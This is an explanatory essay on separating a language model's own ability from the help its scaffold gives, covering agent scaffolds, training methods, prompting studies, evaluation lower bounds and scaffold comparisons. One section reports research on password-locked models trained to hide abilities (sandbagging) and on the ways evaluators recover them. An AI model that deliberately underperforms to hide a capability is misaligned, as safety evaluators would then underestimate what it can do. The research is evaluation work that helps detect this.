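Almost everything SWE-agent's commands did was also possible in the shell, so most of the seven points came from compensating for the model's poor use of the shell, not from giving it new abilities. Proponents of the bridge position expect this kind of scaffolding to become unnecessary.

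In 2025 the same developers released mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple replacement with a core of about 100 lines of Python. The model's only tool is bash, a common Linux shell, and the scaffold adds each command and its output to the end of the history. The SWE-agent team reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solves 74 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent. The team thinks more capable models no longer need many of the tools and special interfaces it built in 2024.

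The scores of 12.47 and 74 per cent are not directly comparable, because SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Gemini 3 Pro may also have seen some of the published fixes in training. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 11 per cent with a plain shell on the earlier subset, and differences between the subsets are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The developers say the simpler agent works "nearly as well", so the older interface may still help slightly. Running both models in both scaffolds on the same tasks would measure how much that benefit has shrunk.

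The scaffolding that survived is close to Yao and colleagues' design. To compare models on equal terms, the SWE-bench team now uses mini-SWE-agent, which it describes as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". Even a scaffold this small involves choices that could affect a score. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the tool-request format that models learn in training, and the team warns that results from the two are not necessarily comparable.

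### How a scaffold's behaviour enters the weights

The simplest way to move a prompt into a model's weights is *context distillation*. A developer runs the model on many inputs with a useful prompt in front of each one and records the outputs. The developer then trains the model to produce the same outputs without the prompt. If c is the prompt, x an input and y an output, training adjusts the new model's probabilities so that

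P_new(y | x) ≈ P_old(y | c, x)

Suppose c is "Work in steps before giving the answer." The recorded outputs contain written steps, so the new model learns to write them without being asked. If the developer keeps only the answers, the new model has to do the whole calculation in a single pass. Nye and colleagues' addition models struggled with this even after learning to add with a scratchpad. Context distillation also copies the old model's mistakes, because the method doesn't check whether y is right.

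In *STaR*, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems whose answers the developer knows. The developer checks the model's answers, trains it on the reasoning that led to right ones, and repeats the process with the improved model. This moves the selection that a scaffold might do among several attempts into training, so the model keeps the benefit afterwards.

Yao and colleagues used a similar method to train ReAct's behaviour into smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion weights. They collected 3,000 transcripts in which ReAct had reached the right answer, and trained the models to reproduce the thoughts and actions. Before this training, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods for both models on HotpotQA, because they couldn't pick up the loop from a few examples. Afterwards, it was the best. The trained 8-billion-weight model beat every prompting method on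 the 62-billion-weight model, and the trained 62-billion-weight model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-weight PaLM.

Yao and colleagues got much worse results when they trained the same models on plain answers or on reasoning without searches. They think this taught the models to memorise facts, some of them possibly false, while the ReAct transcripts taught them how to look facts up. The models trained on those transcripts learned to search through training, but they still needed a scaffold to reach Wikipedia.

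STaR's check can pass bad reasoning that ends in a right answer, and the model is then trained on the mistakes. When Yao and colleagues read 50 right answers that PaLM had reached by chain of thought, they found invented facts or reasoning in 14 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for ReAct.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

Imitating good transcripts also leaves Ross's problem unsolved, since a model that sees only successes learns little about recovering from errors. Ross solved it by letting the network drive while he supplied the correct steering, which gave it examples of getting back to the middle of the track. People can't correct every mistake a language model makes. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own mistakes and replaces human corrections with an automatic reward.

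A simplified training step for a model that is learning to multiply might go as follows.

1. The training program puts the question "What is 48 × 73?" to the model and samples eight solutions, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A checker compares each final answer with 3504. Three solutions are right and get a reward of 1. The other five get 0. The checker ignores the working.
3. The program subtracts the average reward, 3/8 or 0.375, from each reward. The right solutions now have a score of +0.625 and the wrong ones −0.375.
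4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the right solutions become slightly more likely, and those in the wrong solutions slightly less likely, in proportion to the scores.

If r_i is the reward for solution y_i to problem x, and r̄ is the average reward, the adjustment follows the direction

Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇ log P(y_i | x)

where ∇ log P(y_i | x) is the change to the weights that most quickly makes y_i more likely. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that trained R1, also divides the scores by the standard deviation of the rewards.

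Suppose the model split 73 into 70 + 3 and checked the total in the three right solutions, but answered at once in most of the wrong ones. Training then makes the model more likely to split and check on this problem and similar ones, although nobody instructed it to do either. Over a very large number of problems, this can teach a model to do what users once requested with "Let's think step by step."

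If all eight solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will get at least one of the eight right only about 8 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^8). Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen an ability that the model sometimes shows, but it has trouble building one that the model never shows. As Understanding AI explains, longer reasoning eases this limit. Once a model reasons better, it solves some harder problems by itself, and those become useful for training too.

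OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. It can write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, and it generally does better when it writes more. OpenAI said little about how it trained o1, but in January 2025 DeepSeek described how it trained its model R1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers software can check. As training went on, R1's answers became longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. Its developers had not programmed this or deliberately supplied examples of it. However, R1 had already learned from a great deal of human writing, which must have included people stopping to correct themselves, and reinforcement learning taught it when to do the same.

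It matters more to the dispute whether such training helps on unfamiliar problems, because the barrier position expects a model's skills to fail there. Understanding AI reports a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities trained copies of the same model, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning. On problems unlike the training ones, the imitation-trained models got worse with more training, while the models trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as on familiar problems. This gives some support to the bridge position, though it doesn't show how unfamiliar a problem can be before the model fails.

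The scaffolding for search, for example, has shrunk. In 2023, companies that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about their documents usually had the scaffold run one search and paste the results into the prompt. If that search missed the right document, the model had to answer without it. Newer models can write their own queries, read the results and search again, sometimes dozens of times. The scaffold still runs each search, but engineers no longer have to predict which documents the model will need.

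### What carefully written prompts were worth by 2025

If training had absorbed the benefits of clever prompting, carefully written prompts should have lost much of their value. The evidence for this is thinner than popular advice suggests. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first in a Wharton School series, tested common advice such as being polite to the model. Politeness and constraints on the form of the answer each improved performance in some cases and lowered it in others. A model's apparent success also depended heavily on the standard for passing a test.

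This is a good reason to distrust universal rules for prompting, but it doesn't show that prompts matter less than they used to. If politeness helps on one question and hurts on another, the model is still sensitive to wording, and the user can't tell in advance which wording to choose. Marcus and Davis had made much the same complaint about GPT-3.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) comes closer to testing the prediction because it compares three OpenAI models on word problems from GSM8K. One prompt contained only the question. Another also asked the model to think step by step and state the final answer clearly. The most elaborate prompt told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", that it must not use outside common sense, and that it must show every calculation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

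| Model and number of problems | Question only | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.00 | 96.36 | 94.00 |

Khan calls this change the "Prompting Inversion". The strict rules gave the best result on GPT-4o, but on GPT-5 they did worse than the simpler request. According to Khan, the rules kept GPT-4o from adding assumptions but made GPT-5 read ordinary English too literally. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. The expected reading makes it two years old, but under the strict rules GPT-5 took it to be three.

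The result for GPT-4o is weak because Khan ran each problem once and the two prompts were only four right answers apart. If the prompts were equally good and disagreed on just four problems, one of them would win all four by luck one time in eight. The result for GPT-5 is firmer because the prompts were 31 problems apart in the full test. Khan's explanation is less secure than the scores, since it rests on three wrong answers from GPT-5 and some of the worked examples contain mistakes. In one, GPT-4o continues the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with 17, which fits the pattern, but Khan marks it wrong and gives 18 as the answer.

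Despite Khan's title, the table also shows that a simple prompt still helped. "Step by step" cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 79 to 48, raising its score by 2.36 percentage points. When Kojima and colleagues added almost the same words for text-davinci-002 in 2022, its score on GSM8K rose by about 30 points. But GPT-5 had fewer errors left to remove. The words eliminated 39 per cent of its errors and about a third of the older model's, so by that measure they had not become less useful.

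Part of GPT-5's gain may come from how Khan's software found the answers. If a reply had no marked answer, the software took the last number in it, so "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" would count as 40. A request to state the answer clearly could prevent such errors without improving the arithmetic. These errors don't explain why the strict rules did worse, since those rules required a label on the final answer. The safest conclusion is that detailed rules that once helped can stop helping, at least on school mathematics with one family of models.

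Training may also reduce the need for written steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026), Wang and colleagues found that the ability to reason without written steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

### New scaffolds for the new models

These cases show that training replaced particular scaffolding techniques. Models learned to write out steps, choose their own searches and work in a plain shell, so engineers could remove the scaffolding that had done those jobs. But none of the comparisons measures whether the total amount of scaffolding fell, and developers kept building new scaffolds around each generation of models.

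By 2025 the programs built around models included programming tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, research tools that read many web pages and write a report, and systems that let a model use a virtual keyboard and mouse. Some of this scaffolding only gives the model access to things such as web pages or a keyboard, which training can't replace. The rest could be a temporary aid for work that AutoGPT could not have finished, or a sign that people will have to supply new structure whenever the work gets harder. SWE-bench results don't show which is true, because the benchmark tests fixing one reported problem in an existing project, and developers had already learned to train models for that kind of task.

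## Ways to tell a model's ability from its scaffold's, 2023 to 2026

A score on SWE-bench measures a model and a scaffold together. To find out how much of it comes from the model, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed. They also have to decide what it means for a model to be able to do something.

### What "the model can do it" means

Philosophers often explain a person's abilities as the things they would succeed at if they tried. It is unclear what trying would mean for a language model, so the version for models uses the output to judge whether the model is attempting a task. On this account, a model can do a task if there are conditions, such as a suitable prompt, in which it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is attempting the task.

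Changing the input helps to tell whether a model is attempting the task it was given. Suppose a model answers 3504 to "What is 48 × 73?" If it is multiplying, the answer should change when 48 becomes 49 and stay the same when "×" becomes "times". If the prompt is "Whatever I ask, answer 3504. What is 48 × 73?", the model would still answer 3504 with 49 in place of 48, so its correct answer is no evidence of multiplication. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers. GPT-3 wrote that someone who drank grape juice died. If it was finishing a story about a poisoning, not judging whether the drink was safe, its answer is weak evidence that it couldn't judge that.

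Linguists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) discusses the linguist Roni Katzir's objection that this distinction does not apply to language models. People who garble a sentence can recover with more time. Katzir argues that more time can't help a model, because its weights and the text so far completely determine its next-word probabilities, and that its failures are therefore failures of competence. This seems right about a single pass through the network. But text-davinci-002 solved far more word problems when it could write out its steps, so models can benefit from something very like extra time.

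*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a more practical definition. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not provide the capability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from an evaluator if a working prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it.

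The restriction to reasonable help is especially important when a model has a scaffold. A model with a calculator passes the check with 48 and 49 because its answer changes exactly when it should. The check shows that the whole system can multiply, but not whether the model or the calculator does the multiplication.

### Why evaluators treat a score as a lower bound

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Evaluators worry more about scores that are too low than scores that are too high, because a developer who underestimates an ability may release a model that can do serious harm, while one who overestimates it takes some unnecessary precautions.

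An evaluator can try only some of the possible prompts and scaffolds. As Gwern argued, a failure with those doesn't prove that the others would fail too. After release, many more people can look for a prompt or scaffold that works. Greenblatt and colleagues note that people regularly discover new ways around models' safety training, so current methods give only a lower bound on what someone could get a model to do.

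The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the best score it could reach. Evaluators can narrow this gap by working harder, but they can't prove that nobody will find a better method. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore suggests a "safety buffer". Developers would start taking precautions below the level of ability they consider dangerous, to leave room for improvements found later.

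The score is a lower bound on what people can achieve with the model, including with scaffolds. The model's own ability may be less than the score suggests, for example if the scaffold supplied part of the solution. The same score can therefore overstate how general the model is and still understate what people could do with it, which is what matters for a safety decision.

### Putting a number on the gain

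Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that people had tested on different benchmarks, where a five-point gain can represent very different amounts of improvement. They converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced the same gain, which they call the *compute-equivalent gain*.

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
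2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same computation and given the technique.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that it would take to train a model that scores p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights whose developers trained it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It scored higher than the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation as training Toolformer. Since GPT-3 still scored lower, a model without tools would need more than 20 times Toolformer's training computation to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain from the tools is over 20. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1 per cent as much computation as its original training.

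The table gives some of their other estimates, with the cost of running the model compared with its cost without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on programming problems | About 80 times |
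| A trained checker choosing from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. They often had to compare models that differed in other ways, such as Toolformer and GPT-3. They also warn that a gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the computation, since a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

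The measure also can't distinguish revealing an ability from adding one, because both raise the score. The ratio may sometimes have no upper limit. For example, a model with a calendar can look up today's date, which no amount of training on old text would teach it.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared scaffolds for a single model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They built a deliberately simple scaffold with a Linux shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, compared with 62.2 per cent with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. If this were a test for a dangerous ability with a limit of 50 per cent, an evaluator using the simple scaffold would have judged the model safe,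 even though someone using the better one could already exceed the limit.

The 29-point gap has several causes. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the highest-scoring scaffolds usually give the model more tools or use more computation on each problem. They also often build in knowledge of the benchmark, for example by using separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Comparing two total scores doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

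Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54 per cent of tasks with a simple scaffold and 87 per cent with a well-developed one. The forecast for the simple scaffold was too low, since Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 74 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, which is at least as simple as theirs. The forecasters had warned that their method left out the effect of reasoning models, so training probably provided some of what had previously required an elaborate scaffold.

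### Models trained to hide an ability

Another way to elicit an ability is to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. It is hard to know how well this works, because an evaluator who finds no ability can't tell whether the model lacks it or fine-tuning failed to elicit it. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by testing fine-tuning on models in which they had hidden abilities.

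Greenblatt and colleagues trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one case, a programming model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion when the password was missing. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the results with the model's score with it.

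Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programs or worked mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information about how to answer. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

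A model can't learn to program from one example, so a large improvement after training on just one is good evidence that the model already had the ability. The evidence gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because enough training can teach a model something new.

Models fine-tuned on poor examples, written by a weaker model, did better than that weaker model but did not recover their full ability, however many examples they saw. If the evaluators could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the rest. This could matter for models that are better than any person at some task, since nobody could write good examples for them. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning can't estimate what a model would gain from tools or a scaffold, so it doesn't replace tests like those of Pimpale and colleagues.

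Prompting reveals a model's ability less dependably than fine-tuning does. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) tried several methods on password-locked models, which are trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They also tested a kind that is harder to unlock, in which training also changes the model's internal representations when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the second kind's ability to write code.

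Researchers still used password-locked models to test elicitation methods in late 2026. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids using the password even to set up its method, because an evaluator who knew it wouldn't need to elicit anything. Instead, it writes the beginning of the model's answer, which partly restores the hidden ability without any training. It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary models, because an ability that researchers deliberately locked behind one phrase may be easier to unlock than one that a model fails to use for unknown reasons.

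### Knowledge that prompts miss

Hu and Levy studied a simpler way for a prompt to fail, in which a model has learned a rule of grammar but can't answer questions about it. A researcher can ask the model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better English sentence, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences.

Hu and Levy compared models' probabilities with their answers to prompts, using six models, including three versions of GPT-3, and tests of grammar, plausible meaning and next-word prediction. The probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the prompts. The two methods often disagreed about individual sentences. The correlation between them was as high as 0.79 for predicting the next word, but only 0.2 for judging whether a single sentence was good English. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a prompt is not conclusive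 evidence that a model lacks the grammatical rule.

The paper's tests didn't include solved examples, which might have improved the prompted answers, and newer models may answer questions about grammar much better. Evaluators also often can't measure a model's token probabilities directly instead of prompting it. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its models.

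A model's internal activations can hold still more information about the right answer than its output probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if the model had not produced it. They then trained a simple classifier on separate questions to judge from the model's activations whether an answer was right.

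Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones formed eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, while the classifier ranked all eight correctly.

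On average, the classifier's measure of knowledge was 40 per cent higher than the best measure based on output probabilities, with gaps ranging from 14 per cent for Meta's Llama to 57 per cent for Google's Gemma. On 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

For those questions, an evaluator who only sampled answers would have concluded, even after many samples, that the model didn't know. But the result doesn't quite show that the model could have answered. The classifier was an extra component with its own training, and it ranked right answers from the dataset against wrong ones from the model, so it may have responded partly to that difference in source. The models themselves did better at checking answers than at producing them, which suggests that a fairer scaffold would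 list possible manufacturers and have the model judge each one. The list would contain the right answer, but the model would still have to identify it.

### Five tests of a scaffolded result

These studies suggest ways to work out what a scaffold contributed. No single method is enough, but together they rule out most of the common mistakes.

One method is to remove the scaffold's components one at a time. If the score stays the same without a component, the model didn't need it for those tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell sharply without SWE-agent's edit command, so it did need that component. Comparisons from 2026 use the same method on newer models. However, components can substitute for each other, so two of them may each look useless until both are removed. A lower score also doesn't show whether the component drew out an ability the model already had or supplied one it lacked. For example,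 a model can fail at multiplication without the instruction to "work in steps" or without a calculator, but only the calculator supplies the ability.

*Testing on unseen tasks.* A scaffold that helps only on the benchmark its designer worked on may contain the designer's knowledge of that benchmark, and a model that does well only on old tasks may have memorized them. Tasks used to check for these problems should be newer than both the model's training and the scaffold's design, and nobody should adjust the scaffold for them. Hu and Levy took this precaution on a small scale by including sentences from news articles published after the models finished training.

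One way to separate the two is to run a weaker model in the same scaffold. Suppose a strong model scores 30 per cent in a plain loop and 60 per cent in an elaborate scaffold, while a weaker model scores 5 per cent in the plain loop. If the weaker model scores 55 per cent in the scaffold, the scaffold accounts for most of its score. If it scores only 8 per cent, the scaffold depends on abilities that only the strong model has. Voyager was closer to the second case, since it found far fewer items with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4.

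One way to separate a model's ability from its scaffold's is to list the task knowledge that the designer wrote into the scaffold. An instruction to test the code before submitting it would help with almost any program, whereas a description of how one project organises its tests gives the model knowledge specific to that project. Reading the prompts is not always enough, because a designer can add knowledge without writing down any facts. Someone who tries 50 versions of a scaffold on a benchmark and keeps the best one has fitted it to the benchmark's answers, even if every line looks general.

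One way to tell a model's ability from its scaffold's is to count the attempts and find out what selects among them. If a model is right 10 per cent of the time, and a scaffold gives it 20 independent tries and a perfect checker, the system succeeds about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^20), although the model itself is no better. If the scaffold picked one of the 20 answers at random, the system would still succeed only 10 per cent of the time.

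A slightly worse checker greatly lowers the system's success rate. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the scaffold submits the first answer the checker accepts. Each attempt then has a 10 per cent chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 9 per cent chance of producing an accepted wrong one. An accepted answer is right 10 times in 19, and the system succeeds about 52 per cent of the time.

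The attempts also have to be independent. If "right 10 per cent of the time" means that the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, 20 tries are no better than one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) therefore assesses each problem separately. To exclude lucky guesses, it counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it within a fixed compute budget exceeds a set threshold.

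Gekhman and colleagues' results show how much the percentage of right answers depends on the selection in practice. The table gives the average percentage for their three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One answer, always taking the most likely token | 21.2 |
| Random choice from 1,000 samples | 13.3 |
| Most common of the samples | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3 |
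| Sample that the trained classifier scored highest | 23.7 |
| Any right sample, picked out by a checker that knows the answer | 44.3 |

A thousand attempts raised the score by only a point or two when the answer was selected using the model's own probabilities or a vote, but doubled it when the selection used a checker that had the correct answer. In programming, a scaffold can sometimes approximate such a checker by running tests that anyone could have written. On factual questions, a person with such a checker would already have the answer and wouldn't need the model.

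### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same tests help to assess *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), a much-discussed report of failure by reasoning models that Apple researchers published in June 2025. The paper tested the models on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and stacking blocks.

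The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how such models reason.

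Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but anyone can check its main points. One was that the models ran out of tokens. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for twelve disks (4,095 moves) but not for thirteen (8,191), so failures at thirteen disks or more are no evidence about reasoning. But the models were already failing at eight to ten disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,500 to 10,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain why the collapse began there.

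In some answers, the models stopped early and wrote that the pattern continued and the full list would be too long. On the conditional account of ability, such an answer is not an attempt to write the full list, so an evaluator should set it aside instead of counting it as a failure. Answers that contained illegal moves would still count as failures.

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules. A perfect solver would have scored zero on these, so they should not have been in the test. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could reliably write the 31 moves for five disks in Tower of Hanoi.

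Apple's researchers suggested that the model had seen few River Crossing examples in training. If so, this is the kind of failure on unfamiliar tasks that the barrier position predicts. But the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Tower of Hanoi follows a simple rule throughout, while River Crossing requires a search in which most moves don't lead to a solution.

The argument over code is about whether the scaffold should have let the models run programs, which it did not. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, and they did so in under 5,000 tokens. Forbidding code was reasonable for testing whether a model can carry out a long procedure in text without slipping, but not for testing whether it can solve the puzzle, because a short program is a complete solution. However, the program is a textbook exercise,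 so writing it may show only that the models remembered it.

Apple's strongest evidence comes from a test that included the full method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. Their trouble was therefore in following the method for hundreds of moves, where a single mistake ruins the answer, rather than in finding it. A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right would finish seven disks 28 per cent of the time (0.99^127) and eight disks 8 per cent of the time (0.99^255). A small, steady error rate can thus cause a steep drop from one size to the next without any sudden loss of reasoning.

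The experiment supports the claim that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions without tools, but not that this limit is permanent. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, which also allowed no tools.

### How far published tests lag behind the best models

Many studies, unlike Apple's, neither test recent models nor describe their set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor (*Frontier Lag*, 2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. They had the full text of 4,766 and only the abstracts of the rest.

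For 12,668 of the papers it covered, one analysis compared the best model tested with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5. The lag grew by about 4 points a year. In papers from early 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

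The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Most papers didn't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed they were run 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median lag fell to 3.83 points. It was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index. They found no clear difference in model strength between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones, though they had expected the negative papers to use weaker models. The lag therefore seems to be common across academic research rather than peculiar to critics of AI.

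The conclusions in 52.5 per cent of the abstracts were about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at a kind of diagnosis may not learn that the study tested a small, old model with no tools and no reasoning. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many of these conclusions would change with a better model.

The full texts often left out the details a reader would need to judge this. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2 per cent reported whether it was on. Among papers that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6 per cent reported whether it had any. Of the 3,052 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could check in full, 36 reported every setting that applied. For the other 99 per cent, a reader would probably have to run the test again to find out whether a failure came from the model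 or the set-up.

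## The same models tested in different scaffolds, 2026

In 2026 several groups ran the same models in different scaffolds and compared the scores. In one analysis the choice of scaffold explained 0.6 per cent of the variation in scores, while in another it explained more than the choice of model did. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups compared different scaffolds and counted different things as effects of the scaffold.

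### Simple scaffolds against commercial products

Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a programming scaffold, Claude Code and Codex respectively, and optimised it for their own models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, normally uses simpler scaffolds, and some readers suspected that this made its scores too low. In February 2026 METR published a check that measured each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time.

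METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in a scaffold called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one call to the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals, and Triframe then takes the action with the highest rating. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each product with the better of the two simple scaffolds for its model.

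Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of *bootstrap samples*, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. A bootstrap sample is a random selection from the original results, usually as large as the original set, in which some results appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator draws many such samples and counts how often each scaffold scores higher. A clearly better scaffold scores higher in nearly every sample.

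A figure of 50.7 per cent is about what a coin toss would give. Codex's 14.5 per cent leans towards Triframe, but by the usual standard the difference would be statistically significant only if the figure were below 2.5 or above 97.5. These percentages measure how consistent a lead is, not how large. They also don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good, because a comparison on too few tasks can miss a real difference.

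METR looked for problems that might have lowered the products' scores. It corrected some scores where stray spaces had made right answers count as wrong. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the time horizon. The products may also have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively, and the test had no user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often finished with a report that offered to do more if the user wished.

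Models choose tokens partly at random, so a score can change even when the set-up doesn't. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared this variation with the effects of changing the scaffold or the model. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Their hardest tasks were the 45 in SWE-bench Verified that would take a person more than an hour. On these, an exact repeat changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and changing the scaffold also changed a median of 13 per cent. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26 per cent.

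The table gives the number of tasks that three of the models solved out of 45, with repeat runs separated by commas.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No scaffold was best for every model. On a larger set of up to 445 easier tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The extra material did not noticeably raise the average score on these tasks, which fits the bridge position.

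A few pairings did differ by more than chance would explain. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

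### A gap of 28 points on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in each of three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions.

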